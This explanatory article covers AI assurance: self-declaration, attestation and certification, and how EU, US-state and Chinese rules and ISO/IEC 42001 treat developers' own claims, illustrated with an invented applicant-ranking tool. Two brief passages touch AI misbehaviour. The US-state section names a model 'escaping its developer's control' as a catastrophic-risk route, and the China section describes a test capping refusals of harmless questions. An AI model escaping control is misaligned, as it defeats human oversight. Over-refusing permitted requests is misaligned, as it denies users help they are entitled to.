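# Attestation and self-declaration in AI assurance: how developers' documented claims are scored and what the scores are worth

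## What self-declaration, attestation and certification mean

AI assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that an AI system, or the organisation that builds it, meets stated requirements. These people may be customers, regulators, insurers or members of the public the system makes decisions about. Few of them can inspect a system from the inside, so much of their evidence comes from documents the developer wrote. These documents describe where the training data came from, how the developer trained and tested the system, and who in the company is responsible for its risks. Some laws require such documents, and researchers score them on what they contain.

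AI assurance takes its vocabulary from conformity assessment, a field older than AI. The field grew out of the need for makers of electrical goods, telephones and cars to show buyers and authorities that their products meet technical rules. Its terms have narrower meanings than they do in everyday use, and people who write about AI often mix them up.

### Statements and who makes them

The usual definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary standard published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, detailed or general, whether in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. The object assessed can be a product, a process, a person,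 an organisation or a claim.

Attestation is a formal statement that an object has been shown to meet a requirement. It is one step in a procedure that Carnahan and Phelps (2018) describe in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Somebody first sets the requirement. An assessor then gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and somebody decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirement. If it does, somebody issues the attestation, and repeated checks, called surveillance, keep it valid. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, reduces the procedure to plain questions: how the thing should perform, how anyone knows that it does, who says so, and "What about assurances next week?" A test report on its own is only evidence on which somebody may base an attestation.

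ISO/IEC sort attestations by who issues them. The first party provides the object being assessed or is itself that object; for an AI system, this is normally the developer. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control also counts as first party, so paying an outside firm does not by itself make an assessment independent. The second party has a user's interest in the object. This group includes customers, government purchasing offices, consumer groups and the regulators who enforce product law. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

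A first-party attestation is a declaration, commonly called a self-declaration. A third-party attestation is a certification, unless it concerns the competence and impartiality of an assessment body, in which case it is an accreditation. Second-party attestation has no special name. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the standard on suppliers' declarations, tells users to avoid the popular term "self-certification" because it confuses declaration with certification. Legislation does not always follow this usage. US law, for example, requires carmakers to "certify" their own vehicles, which is a declaration in ISO/IEC's terms.

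### The supplier's declaration of conformity

A self-declaration is usually a short document called the supplier's declaration of conformity. Under the 2004 standard, which ISO/IEC confirmed in September 2025, it must identify the issuer and the object, state that the object conforms, list every standard or other requirement concerned, and note any limits on validity. An authorised person signs and dates it. The evidence is usually in separate files. It may come from tests by the supplier, a customer or an independent laboratory, but using outside results does not reduce the supplier's responsibility. Under the standard, someone other than the signatory should review the results, and the issuer must have procedures for re-evaluating the declaration when the design changes significantly. This requirement could be burdensome for developers who update their AI products every few weeks.

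Authorities accept suppliers' declarations because they are cheap and quick. NIST's *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* gives American examples. The Federal Communications Commission accepted them for certain digital devices, though for personal computers it also wanted test results from an accredited laboratory, and the Department of Transportation accepts them for motor vehicles. The EU declaration of conformity is similar. NIST adds that the approach may be unsuitable where it would compromise health, safety or the environment. The American National Standards Institute's Standards Portal website lists conditions under which a supplier's declaration may be appropriate: the market demands or allows it, the risk from non-compliance is generally low, penalties deter non-compliance, and injured parties have efficient recourse. Many AI systems do not obviously meet the low-risk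 condition, and penalties deter only if somebody can notice a false declaration.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research, proposed applying the idea to AI through a form that the supplier of an AI service would complete and its customers would read. The form describes the finished service rather than the model or the dataset, because one service can combine many models and safe components can make an unsafe whole. It covers purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data, models and test results). Sample questions include which datasets the supplier tested on, whether anyone checked the data for bias, and how the service should perform on data unlike its training data. A supplier could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and each change to the service would start a new version.

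Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first because suppliers and customers still had to work out what to include. They thought compulsory outside validation of immature requirements might stifle a young industry, and expected certification to follow, if at all, mainly where the stakes were highest. But they wanted standard metrics and test conditions, because a supplier who picks its own "may choose conditions which present the service in a favorable light". They wanted these standards to be precise enough for customers to reproduce the results themselves, and argued that this could make third-party testing unnecessary.

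The analogy with ordinary products is limited. A kettle maker's declaration lists the standards the kettle meets, but Arnold and colleagues had hardly any such standards to list, and they acknowledged that AI developers had not agreed on metrics or on methods for estimating error. Most of their items therefore call for a description ("Describe the testing methodology") rather than a statement that the service meets a requirement. They also let suppliers skip questions that do not apply and withhold details for competitive reasons. A FactSheet filled in this way is disclosure, and it becomes an attestation in ISO/IEC's sense only when the supplier names a requirement and states that evidence shows the service meets it.

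The same is true of the other documents in use. A datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describes a dataset's origin, main characteristics, possible biases and suitable uses. A model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed at about the same time, describes what a trained model is for and how it performed under a range of conditions. A system card describes a whole AI system, including the safeguards around the model, and reports tests of its behaviour and risks. Technical documentation is the developer's fuller record of purpose, data, training, testing and risk management, and much of it usually stays confidential.

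### Reading, testing and auditing

Reading these documents to check them takes little effort and can expose gaps, vague wording and contradictions between pages, but it cannot show that a clear and consistent page is accurate.

A test examines the system itself. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a set procedure. The result holds for the version and settings tested, which with AI can differ from what customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can pose quite different risks once its operator relaxes a filter, rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to a new tool.

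In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand. The object can be a product, but it is often a practice. Auditors might check, for instance, whether a company holds the safety reviews that its policy requires. They read records and interview staff, and an audit can include tests. An audit can mislead if its scope is too narrow. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an audit is right about the component it covered but wrong about the company's overall risk, because a riskier model or a badly secured server was outside its scope.

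### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, which can involve very different amounts of work on the same claim. *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines both in terms of engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner checking the claim reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts a greater risk, but the work must still raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

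The wording of the conclusion shows which level of assurance applies. IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) explains that for reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion that the information follows the applicable criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner reports only whether anything came to light that suggests it does not. An audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance, while what accountants call a review gives limited assurance.

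Limited and reasonable assurance also require different work. For limited assurance, a practitioner may rely mostly on questioning staff and comparing figures, check fewer items, use quarterly data where monthly data exist, and accept a plausible explanation for an odd number. Reasonable assurance usually requires more testing of the organisation's internal controls and more evidence from outside it. It still does not provide certainty, because practitioners test selectively and much of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". Because limited assurance can range from barely meaningful to just under reasonable, the IAASB requires the report to summarise what the practitioner did. Brundage and colleagues have extended the idea to AI companies with four AI Assurance Levels.

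At both levels, the criteria must be suitable, which means, among other things, relevant, complete and free from bias. Vague expectations do not qualify, so a practitioner cannot give assurance on a sentence such as "we develop AI responsibly" until someone defines what would make it false. Accountants also use the word attestation in their own way. In an "attestation engagement", someone other than the practitioner, often the company, measures the subject against the criteria, and the practitioner then gives a conclusion on the result.

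### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The example is invented. The company's technical documentation contains four statements:

- The company trained the tool on 240,000 applications that eleven client employers received between 2019 and 2024, and every applicant consented.
- The model learned to predict which applicants recruiters invited to interview, after engineers had removed names, photographs and dates of birth.
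- In a test on 20,000 applications that the model had not seen, half from women and half from men, the tool shortlisted 18% of the women and 19% of the men.
- Ruth Adler, the head of product, is responsible for risks from the tool and can suspend it.

A reader can judge from the statement about data whether the source is specific and suits the purpose. A hospital that recruits nurses, for example, would notice that the file does not identify the employers' industries. Checking whether the applicants consented requires the contracts with the employers, the text that applicants saw, and the logs of which files went into training. An interview with the data engineers might reveal a batch of CVs whose purchase nobody recorded. Running the finished tool helps little, because quite different datasets can produce similar rankings. A tester would learn more by sampling the training files and tracing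 each one back to an employer.

A reader can spot a weakness in the training statement from the text alone. A model that learns from recruiters' past choices can learn their prejudices too, and an application without a name may still mention a women's college or a career break. An auditor needs the code and the training logs to find out whether the engineers removed the fields at all. To check whether the removal worked, a tester can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the career break and compare their ranks. If the ranks differ, the removal did not work, even if the engineers did it exactly as the company wrote.

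A reader can divide 18 by 19 from the test result to get about 0.95. This is comfortably above four-fifths, and in American employment practice, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign of discrimination. Arnold and colleagues mention this rule but caution that no fairness threshold holds regardless of context. Records would show who picked the 20,000 applications and how many tests with less favorable results the company ran first. Somebody has to rerun the test to check the figure itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors reproduce a sample of a developer's own evaluations and confirm that the model they examine is the one customers use.

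A rerun that only repeats the company's design can miss a large gap within one type of job. Suppose half the applications from each sex were for warehouse jobs and half for engineering jobs. The tool might shortlist 24% of women and 18% of men for the warehouse, and 12% of women and 20% of men for engineering. The overall rates would be 18% for women and 19% for men, as stated, but in engineering the women's rate would be only 0.6 times the men's. Only a test that breaks down results by job would show this.

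The page gives the risk owner's name, function and power. A reader may also suspect a conflict of interest, since a head of product probably has sales targets. Minutes and incident logs would show whether Adler has ever delayed a release. Interviews would show whether she knows she holds the role and whether the engineers know whom to call. Running the model would not test the statement, but an assessor could run a drill by filing a serious complaint and timing how long it takes to reach her.

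### Disclosed, true, enough

A disclosure score records whether the developer disclosed something, which anyone can check by reading what the developer published. A company gets the same credit for a statement about consent whether or not the consent forms exist. A rival that publishes nothing gets no credit, even if its tool is fairer.

ISO/IEC reserve the word verification for checking whether a claim is true, the "confirmation of truthfulness" through objective evidence, and apply it to claims about past events and results already obtained. For claims about a future use, they use the word validation, which means confirming that the claim is plausible. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes two practical advantages of checking a developer's own claims: the findings tend towards a clear yes or no, and US consumer protection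 law already offers remedies against false claims.

Judging whether what a developer claims is enough requires a criterion from outside those claims. NTIA treats this as a separate type of evaluation, and observes that what counts as problematic discrimination is a normative question for the law and norms of the field to settle. Even a formal standard can be the wrong criterion. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot meets a standard for the electrical safety of its cord, but the standard doesn't cover the heating element. The applicant tool has the same problem. Its reported figures of 18% and 19% are correct, but a woman who applies for an engineering job still has little more than half a man's chance of reaching the shortlist.

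## What laws and standards let developers declare for themselves

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies software that filters or ranks job applicants as high-risk, but it lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The maker of the applicant-ranking tool will therefore be able to sell it throughout the European Union largely on the basis of its own assessment. Providers of systems that mark exams, score people's credit or help officials examine asylum claims can also assess their own products.

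California makes the largest developers publish documents about catastrophic risks and can fine them for false statements. China lets companies test their own chatbots but sets the pass marks.

### The provider's own assessment in the EU

The provider first compiles the technical documentation, following a list in Annex IV of the Act. For the applicant tool, the company would have to expand its single sentence about 240,000 applications to explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. It would also have to support the test result with the metrics used, including any for possible discrimination, and with test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The file also covers the system's design, its accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes, risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and the plan for monitoring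 the system after sale. Small companies may use a simplified form.

The provider then assesses the system under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act and examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk AI. It also verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Annex VI does not require a reviewer from outside the development team, whereas the ISO/IEC standard on suppliers' declarations recommends that someone other than the signatory review the results.

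Many of the requirements leave the provider to decide how much is enough. Under Article 9, the provider must judge the risk that remains after safeguards to be acceptable, and Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it sets no maximum gap between the shortlisting rates of women and men and does not require providers to break down the results by job. A provider could therefore complete every part of the file without noticing that its tool shortlists too few women for engineering jobs. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards to make the requirements more precise, and a provider that follows them gains a legal presumption that its system conforms.

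If the provider is satisfied, it signs the EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. The declaration has much the same contents as other suppliers' declarations, and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. The provider then puts the CE marking on the system, in digital form if the system is sold only digitally. Before the sale, the provider registers the system in an EU database, with a short description of its purpose, the information it uses and its operating logic, plus a copy of the declaration. The public can read most entries, but those on policing and migration go into a restricted section.

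The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years and hand it over when an authority asks. A rejected applicant could therefore find the declaration in the database but not the test results behind it. If the system is substantially modified, the provider must repeat the procedure. A system that keeps learning after sale can change without a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the changes at the first one.

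### Where an outside body takes part

Among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor, for example those that remotely identify people by their faces or infer emotions. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's specifications where these exist, may still choose internal control. Any other provider must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess such systems. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

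The procedure in Annex VII is much more demanding than internal control. The notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data. It can demand further tests, or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can ask for access to the trained model only after other ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. Its certificate for these systems lasts at most four years, and the notified body audits the provider periodically during that time.

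AI in products such as medical devices and lifts follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. The AI Act classes such AI as high-risk only if that law already requires a third party to assess the product, so third-party assessment is normal for products but rare for software that makes decisions about people.

### Dates and fines

Nobody has to follow the high-risk procedure yet. It was originally due to apply to systems such as the applicant tool from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 and those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry. PubAffairs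 Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted the necessary standards and support measures to be in place first.

Other parts of the Act do apply. The transparency rule in Article 50(2) requires generators of synthetic text, images, audio and video to put machine-readable marks on their output, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists 2 December 2026 as the deadline for older generators to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

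Under the Act, a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority or notified body in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A provider that receives no request can't commit this offence. A provider whose system breaks the rules faces a larger fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but only if someone discovers the breach.

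### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Most large Western developers signed it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

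The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item with its intended reader. Companies that build products on the model receive information on its inputs and outputs, licence, intended uses and the type and origin of its training data. Details of computing power and energy consumption go only to the authorities, and only on request. Signatories must keep the documentation for ten years after the model's release, but they do not have to publish the form. The public gets a separate summary of the training content, which the Act itself requires.

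The chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept and how they will measure them. For each model, they then send the AI Office a Model Report with the results of the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead with release. They publish summaries only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office sees far more than customers or outside researchers do. The AI Office can request further information and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, including for misleading answers.

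The Code goes further than internal control by requiring signatories to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk. A developer can skip this evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. The second exception reflects how few qualified evaluators there are, but it also gives developers less reason to search hard.

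### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier models, which all three define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These laws would not cover the applicant tool. The laws address catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model might do so by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

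The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the law known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, secure unreleased models and use third parties to assess risks. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law allows them to use none.

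The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this text but requires a large developer to describe its practices "in detail". The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also follows the Californian model but requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify the claims more easily. All three laws let developers redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

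| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers publish | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports, redacted audit report |
| Highest fine for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
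| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Yearly |

California, New York and Illinois each prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely trusted a poor test may have a defence. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only large developers can be fined, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York and Illinois also limit these fines to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaks the ban does not face them.

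Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company that only just counts as large, a $1 million fine equals 0.2% of annual revenue, and the damage to its reputation might well cost more.

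According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law firm Latham & Watkins found no similar duty in the Californian or New York laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the law that governs its framework, reports and public statements. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report on internal controls and material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

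Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is true of the processes, since an auditor could discover that a company released a model without the safety review its framework requires. But the company writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, so a company with lax thresholds could pass easily. The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so the first reports, due in 2028 at the earliest, may differ widely in how much the auditors checked.

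### China's numerical pass marks

China has set numerical thresholds, which the EU and the American states have mostly left to developers. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require a security assessment of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the technical rules in a 2024 document, TC260-003. A national standard that took effect in November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, largely keeps them.

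The rules list 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. An item or answer is acceptable if it shows none of these risks. The main tests are:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
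| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything. Providers may do the assessment themselves or hire an outside firm. If they do it themselves, the 2024 document requires at least three responsible people to sign the report. The provider then submits the report to the cyberspace authorities as part of its application, and officials can test the service before approving its public release. Chinese self-assessment therefore leads to a government decision, unlike internal control in the EU.

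Numerical pass marks make it much easier to tell whether a claim is false, but the provider can still influence the result. It compiles the question bank, which must contain at least 2,000 questions, and its staff may judge the answers. A model that answers 89% of such questions acceptably should fail, but by chance it would pass about one in six tests of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. If the provider ran five of these tests with fresh questions and reported only the best result, that model would have about a 60% chance of passing. The pass marks also reflect the government's priorities, and a model could meet all of them while giving users misleading answers about politics.

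### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can seek outside certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023, without waiting for a law to require it. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation manages its AI. Under the standard, the organisation sets objectives, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and incident reporting. The organisation selects the controls it needs and justifies any it leaves out.

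ISO and IEC write the standard, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates, normally after a two-stage audit. The first stage concentrates on documents and the second on whether staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. It applies to a stated scope, which may leave out some of a company's products, so a buyer should check that it covers the product on offer.

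At the company with the applicant tool, a certification auditor could check that Ruth Adler has authority over the tool's risks and that the engineers follow the testing procedure. The auditor might read the test report as evidence that the procedure works. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the gap between women and men, and certification does not require the auditor to run the model. The certificate would stay valid through updates that change the model's behaviour if the company managed the updates properly. It does not replace an assessment under the AI Act, and European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for that purpose.

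### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of safeguards: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

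The Accord had no deadlines until December, when its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed dates with the administration. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract, before anyone has examined a model.

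According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She warns about assessments with a narrow scope and evaluators that helped design the controls they now assess. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' own work.

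Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. It issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, so it has an interest in how signatories choose their auditors. Her objection is still sound, and the Illinois law shows that legislators can deal with part of it in a few sentences. Illinois bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result, though it does not expressly bar a firm from auditing controls it helped to design. The law also lets developers comply through equivalent federal rules, but only if those require independent audits at least as strict in substance. A voluntary accord that leaves "independent" undefined would hardly meet this condition.

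### Why legislators accept self-declaration

Self-declaration is cheaper than verification, which the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated would add €3,000 to €7,500 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. A start-up with several products would notice this expense, and Desai herself warns that assurance too costly for small firms would leave gaps in the market. Cost is a weak argument for letting the largest developers declare for themselves. An audit of a frontier developer would cost far more than the Commission's estimate, but a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford one.

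Self-declaration is also quick, because a provider can assess an update as soon as its engineers finish testing. An outside body has to schedule the work and learn how the system is built. If every substantial modification had to wait for an assessor, some companies would delay safety fixes along with new features, and others would probably try to describe their changes as minor.

The shortage of skilled assessors may be the best reason for caution about requiring outside assessment. The preamble to the AI Act cites the current experience of professional certifiers, and the different nature of the risks, as grounds for limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A certifier that knows how to test a lift doesn't necessarily know how to test a hiring model. Compulsory assessment by people without the skills would make honest developers pay and wait for a certificate that buyers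 would have little reason to trust.

A developer that assesses itself, however, decides what to test, judges the results and profits from a favourable answer. Even an honest team can miss a fault because it shares the assumptions of the people who built the system. A dishonest developer risks little unless an authority asks for its documentation, and authorities do not always look, as the enforcement of New York City's law on hiring tools has shown. CE marking has also failed at times for other products. The people at risk often cannot act as a check either, because the fault is harder for them to notice than a kettle that doesn't boil. For example, a woman whom the applicant tool ranks too low sees only a rejection.

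The rules are partly responsible for the shortage of assessors, since few firms will train specialists whom nobody has to hire. Illinois gave auditors and developers about eighteen months between the signing of its law and the first audits. Article 43(6) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission move hiring tools and other self-assessed uses to outside assessment without a new act of Parliament and Council. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

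## Theory: when a developer's statement should be believed

Under the EU's internal control procedure, a provider assesses its own system and then signs a declaration of conformity. How much a buyer should believe the declaration depends on how often providers of non-compliant systems also sign one. Economists have modelled such statements since the 1970s, mostly with used cars, diamonds and company shares in mind.

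### What a declaration adds to confidence

Suppose 70% of the systems on a market comply with a requirement, and all their developers declare compliance. If 90% of non-compliant developers also declare it, then out of 100 systems, 70 have true declarations and 27 have false ones. A buyer who sees a declaration should then be 70/97, or 72%, confident that the system complies, barely more than the 70% they would have started with. If only 20% of non-compliant developers declare compliance, there are 6 false declarations and confidence rises to 70/76, or 92%.

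These figures follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds of compliance after the evidence = odds before × (share of compliant systems that produce the evidence ÷ share of non-compliant systems that produce it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Milgrom proved in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that one piece of evidence is more favourable than another, whatever the reader believed beforehand, exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave a reader's confidence unchanged. If every developer would say that it takes safety seriously, the statement has a ratio of 1, even when it is true.

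Now suppose the buyer ignores the declaration and has a laboratory run a test that 90% of compliant systems and 20% of the others pass. A pass raises the buyer's confidence that the system complies to 91%. This fallible test is almost as informative as a declaration in the market where few developers lie, and far more informative than one in the market where most do. But this holds only if the buyer sees the result whether the system passes or fails. If a developer runs five such tests in private and reports a single pass, the pass means much less, because 67% of non-compliant systems would pass at least one of five independent tests.

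| Evidence the buyer sees | Compliant systems that produce it | Other systems that produce it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, where most non-compliant developers declare | 100% | 90% | 72% |
| Declaration, where few do | 100% | 20% | 92% |
| Pass on one independent test | 90% | 20% | 91% |
| One reported pass from five private tests | Nearly 100% | 67% | 78% |

The starting share of compliant systems, 70%, can also fall. Buyers who cannot tell true declarations from false ones will pay the same for both. Brundage and colleagues warn that responsible developers of frontier AI then bear higher safety costs, while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense". If this drove the share of compliant systems down to 50%, a declaration in the market where most developers lie would justify only 53% confidence that the system complies.

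### Why silence could be bad news

Nobody can look up what share of non-compliant developers would declare compliance. But one argument implies that buyers can learn the truth even from sellers who would rather hide it, as long as those sellers can't lie.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as they like, but whatever they say must be true. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers will pay more. An unlabelled box therefore holds at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to disclose the number too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, and one who hears "at least six" should conclude that it holds exactly six.

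The general proof supposes that sellers of good and bad products make the same vague statement. Buyers would then offer a price between the two products' values. The seller of the good product could get more by revealing the truth, so would not make the vague statement. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers never return. Milgrom reaches the same result and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that the seller withholds only unfavourable information, so the seller's best reply is to disclose everything.

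On this argument, if the maker of the applicant-ranking tool publishes its overall shortlisting rates but not its rates by job, an employer should assume the worst rates by job that fit the overall figures, because a company with good ones would publish them. Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure adds nothing when disclosure is free. Such a law might even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits hide the important facts among irrelevant ones. He asked readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", since it fails when disclosure is costly.

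According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of what AI developers know about the data they used, the safety problems that arose during development and their models' performance in internal evaluations remains undisclosed. The argument's assumptions help to explain why.

Grossman assumed that anyone could check a claim afterwards at no cost, as a buyer can count apples. He noted that this assumption fails when a doctor claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has defined "best". A claim that a model is "robust" has the same problem. The applicant tool's statement that every applicant consented is precise enough to check, but a buyer could not do so cheaply.

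Documents take relatively little effort to prepare, but disclosing them can also harm a developer by helping its competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous. A public warning lets others prepare defences, which also benefits the laboratory. But advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced laboratory more, because its lead is more valuable.

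Invented numbers illustrate the effect in Ding's formulas. Suppose a laboratory gains 4 points from issuing a warning, but if the rival accelerates in response, an advanced laboratory loses 4 points and a less advanced one loses 2. Preparing the warning uses up between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Advanced laboratories make 60% of the dangerous findings, and the rival gains from accelerating only if it is at least 50% sure that the laboratory is advanced. The rival then accelerates after half of all warnings, and advanced laboratories publish only 20% of their dangerous findings, while less advanced ones publish 30%. More than three-quarters of the dangerous findings stay secret, even though every warning is verifiable and readers are perfectly rational.

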